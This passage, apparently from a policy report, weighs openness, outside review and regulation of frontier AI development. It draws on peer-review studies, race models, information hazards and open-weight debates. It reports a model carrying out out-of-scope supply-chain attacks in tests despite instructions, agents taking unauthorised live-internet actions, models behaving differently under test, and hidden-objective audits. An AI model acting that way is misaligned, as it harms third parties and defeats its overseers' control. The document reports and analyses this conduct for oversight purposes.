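He used to think openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The example applies less well to rivalry between American companies, which probably spy on one another less effectively.

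Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish the weights, since terrorists could use them. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a system reached a set score, its developer would publish its best internal test results. The developer would also publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company used internally. He is less confident in these proposals than in the argument for them.

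### When more reviewers find more faults

Kokotajlo claims that his proposals would put "10x-1000x more brainpower" into checking safety. This is plausible as a count of people, since 10,000 researchers are over 300 times as many as 30 insiders. How many more faults they would find depends on how hard the faults are to notice. The table assumes that each reviewer has the same independent chance of noticing a given fault.

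| Chance that one reviewer notices the fault | 30 reviewers | 300 reviewers | 30,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra reviewers hardly matter for an obvious fault, because insiders would probably find it anyway. They help most with faults that only a few people know enough to recognise. If nobody can see the relevant evidence, or everyone shares the assumption that hides the fault, even 30,000 reviewers will miss it.

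People who could check a system for mistakes often don't. In March 2012 the volunteers behind OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released a version with a serious fault, later named Heartbleed. Anyone could read the code, but two years passed before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently reported the fault. They found it at nearly the same time, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find once skilled people looked.

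Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would have more reason to look for mistakes, because a model close to AGI would be fascinating and a published discovery could make someone's career. But they might all study the same few interesting questions and leave dull work, such as checking network settings, to somebody else.

### What peer review catches

Experiments with planted errors show how much experts notice when asked to look. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

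On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. The error they reported most often was biased randomisation, meaning the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers spent about two hours on each manuscript, judging by figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

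If all nine errors were equally easy to notice and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would together find about 5.7 of them. Real panels probably find fewer, because their members tend to notice the same easy errors.

These counts may understate what reviewers can do. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor, unknowingly took part in a BMJ experiment of this kind. She wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. Stopping there is sensible when reviewing for a journal, but it would be dangerous when reviewing an AI system, because a developer might fix the three reported faults and then run the system with the others still in it.

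Real errors seem no easier to find than the planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

False assumptions may be the hardest errors to spot. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur reports a preliminary finding that the BMJ's reviewers dealt well with errors in a study's methods or statistics but were much less aware of errors in the beliefs on which the study rests. AI researchers who all believed that a certain kind of training was harmless could miss a danger in the same way.

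#### Two committees, one paper

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice had two independent committees judge the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2021 repeat, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 were rejected by the other.

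Cortes and Lawrence attribute roughly half of the variation in scores to reviewers' personal opinions, and conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That is somewhat encouraging for safety, where reviewers mainly need to recognise bad work. But in some of the 2021 cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them.

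The committees also flagged papers that raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The second committee flagged 3 of the first committee's 23 papers, or 13%. If it caught the same share of all the troubling papers, there were about 169, and the two committees together found 42 of them. The estimate is crude, because it rests on three papers and assumes that every flag was justified, but two teams examining an AI system could compare their lists of faults in the same way. If the lists barely overlapped, both teams probably missed many faults.

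#### Reviewing under heavy load

Reviewers now have far more to read. Annual submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled between 2021 and 2026, from 9,122 to 30,709, and rose by 42% between 2025 and 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). About a fifth of the 2026 submissions to ICLR, another large conference, had no author who would review in return. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites findings that more than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained invented references, and that AI very likely wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Invented references are among the easiest faults to check, so reviewers probably gave these papers little attention.

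However, there is no clear evidence that the typical review has got worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews at computer science conferences, based on several indirect measures. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise found that decisions were no more arbitrary in 2021 than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. The number of careless reviews could still have grown without lowering the median.

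AI systems may eventually do much of the checking. The best of the AI reviewers tested in *ProReviewer* (2026) noticed 27% of 115 errors, each planted in a different paper, which is close to the rate for the BMJ's human reviewers. But the models in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) at first found the basic errors planted in ten psychology papers so easily that the errors had to be made subtler, often by deleting information a reader would need. Missing information seems harder to notice than a wrong statement. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models were poor at spotting flaws when asked for a general review but did better when told to look for errors. Any person or program examining the lone developer's system should therefore start with a list of specific things to check.

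### Review that comes before the run

Journal reviewers normally see a paper after the experiment is over, so rejecting it can't undo any harm the experiment did, and the authors can still try another journal. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that even diligent conference reviewers have only a few weeks, and proposes a place to publish corrections later. Those corrections would help readers, but they couldn't prevent harm caused by the first run.

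A medical ethics committee is a better model than journal review, because it must approve a trial before the first patient enrolls. Many large trials also have a monitoring board that sees early results and can recommend stopping. For AI, people in these roles would ask how the developer has restricted the system's network access, who watches the logs and what result would end the run. They would have less evidence than a journal's reviewers, since most of the results wouldn't exist yet. But they could run their own tests and question the developer, which the BMJ's reviewers couldn't do.

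### What outsiders have found in unreleased systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some models before release with the developers' cooperation. After two years of testing, it could still get around the safeguards of every system it had examined, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers took to find a general way around a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is strong evidence that outsiders find weaknesses when they know what kind to look for, and that developers can make these weaknesses rarer.

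AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a more worrying fault. AISI gave the model a security exercise inside a simulation, with the safeguards that block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people will install) on targets outside the exercise's scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the attacks still happened occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope.

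OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI and AISI tested different situations, so both results may be correct. But someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have expected AISI's result, which is a good reason to have testers who don't work for the developer.

The finding did not delay the release. OpenAI began rolling out the model on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI published its results on September 28, so the public learned of the problem after customers had started using the model. AISI may have warned OpenAI privately earlier, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

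#### What the testers could miss

AISI says the main weakness of its result is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. Its testers also drew on earlier incidents to decide what to look for. Kokotajlo most fears failures that no previous model has shown, and AISI calls detecting them an "urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security.

A test that finds no problem is therefore hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This result would be reassuring if the models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test.

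The kind of access reviewers have may matter more than their number. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but it suggests that Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers might miss a hidden aim that a few people with full access would find.

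Good testers can also misjudge a model's abilities. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had misconfigured the network, which gave the models a better starting position than it intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had no human defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-guarded company would fare.

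Outside testing adds some danger. According to AISI's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes, AI agents in AISI's tests took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts in July 2026, sometimes against real people and organisations. AISI knows of no resulting harm. If reviewers run the lone developer's system, they need to isolate it at least as carefully as the developer should.

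### Errors in widely used tests

Researchers judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, standard sets of problems with known answers. Thousands of people use the popular benchmarks, so one might expect somebody to have found any serious mistakes in them long ago.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after 93 software developers helped screen out faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

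Mathematicians had written and reviewed the difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but a corrected version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. MMLU, an older benchmark with questions on 57 subjects, had been in use for about four years when Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that more than 6% of its questions contained errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% contained errors.

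Most users of a benchmark run it and compare the scores, and very few check the answers. The auditors found the errors by checking problems one by one. Some of these errors are dangerous because they make models look weaker than they are. If the lone developer's system had failed a test that rejected its correct answers, outsiders might have dismissed the announcement as a bluff.

### What reviewers would find in the invented case

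Suppose the lone developer gives a small team of reviewers full access for one of the eight weeks.

| Possible fault | What reviewers would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An open route to the internet | Network settings and logs | They would probably find it within days |
| An exaggerated claim of ability | A chance to try the system on new tasks | They would usually find it |
| A mistake in the developer's tests | The test code and raw results | They would find it if someone had the job of checking |
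| Unauthorised behaviour of a known kind | Realistic simulations and many runs | They would probably see some of it |
| A harmful aim that the system hides | Weights, training data and better methods than now exist | They could easily miss it |
| A danger that experts have not imagined | An idea nobody has had | They would almost certainly miss it |

The faults near the top of the table are probably also the most common, and fixing them would greatly reduce the immediate danger. A system that can't leave its rented machines is much less able to harm anyone, whatever its aims. The review would probably also settle whether the developer was bluffing, which would make a stop unnecessary in most cases.

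The thousand-person company probably has staff who can find an open network connection, so outsiders would add most by questioning assumptions the staff share and testing claims the company would like to believe. If the developer publishes everything, many people could find a fault, but nobody would have a duty to look for one. A stranger might also run the system before anyone reported the fault.

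How much a clean report should reassure people depends on how likely the reviewers were to catch the fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, and that the reviewers never raise a false alarm. If they would catch the fault 70% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 3%. If they would catch it only 10% of the time because the system would hide it, the chance falls only to about 9%. The reviewers should therefore say which faults they could have detected, so that a judge does not mistake a clean network check for evidence about the system's aims.

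## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The lone developer can show outsiders some parts of the work and withhold others. Reviewers who check the network settings don't need a copy of the model, and most of the public would rather know what the system is for than read its code.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Model weights belong on the list too, because anyone who has them can run and alter a system without repeating the expensive training.

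| Item | Who gains if the developer publishes it | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code (programs that train and run the system) | Researchers who want to check the work or build on it | A careless rival who could finish the system sooner |
| Science (papers, algorithms, ideas) | Other researchers and students | A skilled team that lacked one idea |
| Data (training material and test records) | Auditors looking for errors | People searching it for private or dangerous details |
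| Safety techniques | Other developers and the public | Someone trying to get around them |
| Capabilities (test results and forecasts) | Governments and workers who need to prepare | Rivals deciding how many corners to cut |
| Goals (purpose, plans, who is in charge) | Everyone the system might affect | Hardly anyone, though the developer could lie |
| Weights | Users who can't afford to train a model, and researchers who study its insides | Anyone with enough chips |

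Bostrom thought almost any extra openness would do good in the near term, because it spreads useful technology cheaply. For the longer term he favoured openness about safety techniques and goals but worried about sharing science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will probably be close together when one of them is about to build superintelligence. Suppose making the system controllable takes six months of work after everything else is ready. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a competitor who skipped it.

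He also argued that outside reviewers would help more with safety than with capability. Developers get constant feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. This is a good argument for showing the work to reviewers, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody.

The best policy may change. A project could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop later, since rivals would have learned the early results anyway. But an openness policy that a developer can reverse is a poor guarantee that it will share the benefits. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, Altman said that anything it developed would be available to everyone. After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until 2025.

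In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested that a developer could publish the part of the source code that defines what the system is trained to achieve, called the objective function, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then judge whether the objective was acceptable. This would be useful but could mislead people, because a trained system may not have the aims its developer wrote down. Krakovna also thought papers and data were safer to share than code, since it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. AI agents that write code have probably made this easier.

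### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

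Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. They don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

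*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety level to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity *e* at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the gap is 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Publishing source code would tend to narrow the gap and increase the risk. But halving enmity to 0.25 with a gap of 0.2 also lowers the risk to 20%, so persuading rivals that they will share in the benefits can help as much as doubling the lead.

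#### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, or even about their own. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is high, skill matters more in the race than cutting corners.

| µ | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If each team knows both |
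|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because teams that don't know where they stand can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. But a developer who has tested a system is no longer ignorant and must choose between the last two columns, where publishing the results is safer in the first two rows. If the enmity were 1, keeping results private would be at least as safe in every row. The finding that ignorance is safest is therefore a weak argument for ordinary commercial secrecy.

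Adding teams can also raise the risk, from 42% with two teams to 67% with five when µ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and everyone's capability is public knowledge. Code that lets more people compete could therefore be dangerous even if it didn't help the second-best team.

These results depend on strong assumptions: every precaution slows a team down, only the winner's AI matters, the teams can't make a binding agreement, and outsiders can't find faults or force anyone to slow down. If a published safety technique let developers take precautions without losing time, the trade-off between safety and speed that the model depends on would largely disappear. Nobody has measured enmity or capability on the model's scales, so the percentages show whether risk rises or falls but are not forecasts.

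### Racing because the rival seems reckless

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers deciding whether to deploy AGI first. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both developers suffer a loss *D*. Deploying first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out when a developer compares them.

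Suppose π is 80%, *V* is 20, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Deploying first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and coming second is worth −20. Each developer would rather deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the choice, because it makes both options worse by the same amount.

Distrust gives developers another reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 70%, coming second is worth −30. Deploying first is then no worse, even if the prize is worth nothing (0 − 20 − 10 = −30). Two developers can each believe this about the other, so the more they fear a catastrophe, the faster they race. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap and thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing in roughly this way.

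The weak point is the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy anyway. If waiting might lead both to wait, or give the rival time to make its system safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for each other, though neither stopped competing.

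Developers can reduce this distrust by publishing their safety methods, provided the methods are good. Publishing evidence that a system is nearly finished could increase distrust. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while AGI is far off, but to set off a sprint when a developer learns that its rival is about to win. That is a reason to give results from late-stage tests to independent reviewers before rivals see them.

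### True information that does harm

Some information is dangerous even without a race. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a *data hazard*, because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb was an *idea hazard*, because capable physicists could work out the details. Pointing to a dangerous possibility that is already public can create an *attention hazard*, because it saves an attacker the trouble of searching.

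The lone developer's weights are a possible data hazard. The announcement may be an idea hazard if it is true, because other people would learn that one person can automate AI research and would try to do the same. The developer can't take back the announcement but can still decline to explain which method worked.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that people who discover an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, as some did with the hydrogen bomb article. Reviewers who find something dangerous should therefore avoid hinting at it in public. A plain statement that they have withheld some technical details is less likely to prompt people to search for it.

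At a conference in Prague, someone asked five panellists whether a scientist should publish an AGI that was evil or useful only for malicious purposes. Two said no, one wanted to leave it in trustworthy hands, and an investor joked that the scientist should sell it to him. Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military's research agency, said to publish at once, according to Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?*. She had earlier argued that people might find good uses for such a system, but the questioner then insisted there were none. That makes the question too easy, because real research usually has both good and bad uses, and someone has to compare them.

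### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them. Attackers gain little if they could have discovered the information themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. The greatest danger comes from people who could apply a discovery but not make it. Defenders gain most when they did not already know of the danger, a good remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

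Software flaws often meet these conditions. The company that made the program can usually write a fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Burglars could use the method immediately, but the only simple and complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which was expensive in a large building. The bird flu experiments posed a harder problem, because knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a dangerous virus and also help an attacker make one.

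People arguing about AI have often borrowed their reasoning from software security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and reviews with the model. It released larger versions in stages. Critics replied that attackers would build their own and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that holding back the weights was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before disclosing software flaws.

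That comparison is weak because developers may be able to fix a program in a month, but there is no similar fix for readers who believe fake text. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been unnecessary, but it had few drawbacks, and OpenAI could not have known the outcome beforehand.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule while the information is secret, but once strangers have it, withholding it protects nobody and may keep defenders uninformed.

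"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) concludes that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software. However, the paper mainly considers deliberate misuse, and a lone developer's system might do harm without an attacker. Some faults in AI projects are also easy to fix. If reviewers find that a common tool leaves a route to the internet open, other developers can close it the same day, so the reviewers should warn the tool's maker and then publish the fault.

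### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might power a bomb, and he feared Germany would build one. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and not publish if uranium did release neutrons.

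Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons at Columbia University on March 3. Two weeks later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Within days they learned that Joliot's team had published its evidence on March 18, and Fermi decided that withholding the Columbia results made no sense.

Szilard kept trying, but Joliot would not cooperate. The historian Spencer Weart says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that the French team expected everyone to know soon anyway. On April 22 the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. Two days later the German physicists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's War Office about a possible new explosive.

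Joliot had a point, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and German physicists could probably have measured the neutrons themselves. But his decision made secrecy pointless for everyone else. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the results would come out if even one team thought publishing them was harmless.

Physicists did eventually keep quiet, but Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* dates fairly complete self-censorship to more than a year after the first attempt, when Europe was already at war. This secrecy may have hindered German reactor research. The Americans withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists wrongly concluded in 1941 that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, partly because the German army also thought sufficiently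 pure graphite would cost too much.

The silence had a drawback too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that both countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The episode suggests that AI developers have a better chance of keeping a hard-won technical detail secret than a general idea that several teams are about to reach. The lone developer should assume that others can guess the idea of building research agents around a downloaded model. It would be more useful to withhold an unusual method that makes those agents far more capable.

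### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights fear that a few companies will decide who may use the most powerful technology. In the 2015 interview that announced OpenAI, Altman argued that most people are good and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nobody could resist an owner who misused an AI vastly stronger than any other.

There are also practical arguments for publishing a model's weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw it. Researchers can study the weights directly, as the successful teams did in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. Secrecy may not last long anyway, since open models have lately trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Thieves may also steal closed weights and use them while honest people still have no access.

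In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered OpenAI's founders with a story. In the 1920s, rich and clever people worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, and they send the instructions to every household. Within a week, somebody makes a small mistake while building one and destroys half the world.

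Alexander compares AI development to a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Good can win only if she has much better researchers. If she publishes her work before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person decides when it is used. Alexander accepts that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control. But he thinks neither is likely, and he thinks a company with too much power would be a much smaller disaster than extinction.

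So far, AI has improved more gradually than in his most frightening scenario. Careless people have had models close to the frontier for years, and humanity has survived. This is evidence against the view that every open release is reckless, but we can infer little from it about a future system that could escape control. Altman's hope that good people with AI can contain bad ones also depends on defence being about as easy as attack. Bostrom adds that if many people run copies of one model, the copies may all have the same fault.

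#### Why a release is different from a service

No one can recall published weights. A company that finds a fault in a model running on its own machines can change or withdraw the model for all its users. If it has published the weights, it can offer a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the faulty one can keep using it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that users can also easily and cheaply remove the safeguards in published weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards without noticing. Licences offer little protection, since Meta's terms forbade military use of its open models and Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway. Methods for making safeguards harder to remove or erasing dangerous knowledge from a model are at an early stage.

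A developer can release weights later but can't take them back, so a short delay may be valuable. Suppose waiting a month deprives users of 1 unit of benefit, and there is a 2% chance that tests during that month will find a fault that would do 200 units of harm. Waiting then prevents 4 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit users lose. But if nobody is running tests, or the tests couldn't find the fault, users lose the benefit and waiting prevents no harm. A developer who keeps delaying should be able to say what the next test might reveal.

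#### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a middle course in a report dated July 2025 and posted in February 2026. Evaluators would test each model against specific threats, such as help with making biological weapons. Developers could publish the weights of models that pass. Riskier models with clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as some medical databases do now. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox that prevents them from copying its weights. Some models might never be safe enough to publish.

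The proposal depends on common standards, because one developer's caution achieves little if another releases something similar. In 2025 Anthropic treated its Opus 4 model as potentially dangerous because it might help people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights closed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so DeepSeek's model may have been safer, but there was no shared test for comparing the two.

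Giving copies to approved researchers is also risky. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. A sandbox avoids most of that risk, though it would frustrate researchers who need to change the weights. Tiered access also raises a political objection, because whoever assigns the tiers decides who may use powerful AI. Yann LeCun fears this kind of central control.

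Tiered release is still better than a single rule for every model. It leaves most models open and reserves the strictest limits for those that could do lasting harm if released by mistake even once. Researchers studying models in the most dangerous tier should work on guarded machines instead of receiving copies.

### What the lone developer should do with each item

The decisions in the table apply to the eight weeks before the system is finished, and reviewers could relax most of them if they found that the developer was bluffing.

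| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and plans | Publish | Outsiders need to know what the developer intends, and the information helps few attackers |
| Safety techniques | Publish | Other developers can copy them, but reviewers should hold back details that would help someone evade the monitoring |
| Capabilities | Share with reviewers only, then publish a summary | Reviewers can check the claim before it alarms the public or spurs rivals |
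| Science | Share with reviewers only | A new method for automating AI research might be the one idea that others lack |
| Source code | Share with reviewers only | Reviewers need it to find faults, but a stranger could use it to finish the system |
| Data | Share with reviewers only | It may contain private or dangerous material, though the developer can publish a general description |
| Weights | Withhold | Reviewers can examine them on isolated machines, and nobody should take a copy away |
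| Working attacks that the system has found | Withhold | Only the owners of the affected software need them, so that they can repair it |

If the developer objects that outsiders will steal the method, reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements and work on the rented machines, which would protect most trade secrets. If the developer still refuses to show anyone the code, publishing the goals and safety techniques would do little to reassure people, because nobody could check that the system matched the description.

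The company with a thousand staff should divide its work in much the same way but publish its capability summary sooner, because Kokotajlo's warning about secret AGI applies mainly to companies like this. It can announce that a system has passed a stated threshold without explaining how it built the system.

The developer who publishes everything has already released most of the items in the table, but can still withhold the next set of weights and any unfinished methods. The developer should now publish known faults quickly, with instructions for fixing them, because careless strangers already have the system and the people trying to run it safely need the warning most.

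## Running open research under regulation

Outsiders can examine the lone developer's work only if the developer agrees. Under regulated openness, developers would have to disclose their research to outside reviewers and the public, while withholding the dangerous details. The procedure could have seven steps:

1. The developer registers the project before training begins.
2. The developer publishes a safety case for the next stage of work.
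3. Independent evaluators examine the system before each larger training step.
4. Outside researchers get monitored access to the system.
5. The developer reports serious incidents within days.
6. Employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.
7. An official named in advance can halt the work.

Parts of this procedure already exist in the United States, as laws or promises.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Who it covers |
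|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with risk plans and audits from January 2028 | Registration, risk plans, yearly audits, incident reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, without audits | The same developers, except universities doing academic research |
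| California SB 813 | State criteria due by January 2028 | Standards for state-approved evaluators | Evaluators who apply |
| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Registration and independence rules | AI auditors |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Permanent employee-level access | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily |

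### Registration and the safety case

Registration requires little of developers and gives officials someone to call. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, or $56,000 over eight weeks. The statement could easily become a formality, because it mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts, though the state agency can ask for more. Officials would learn more from the planned computing power, the location of the machines and the date the system will first have internet access.

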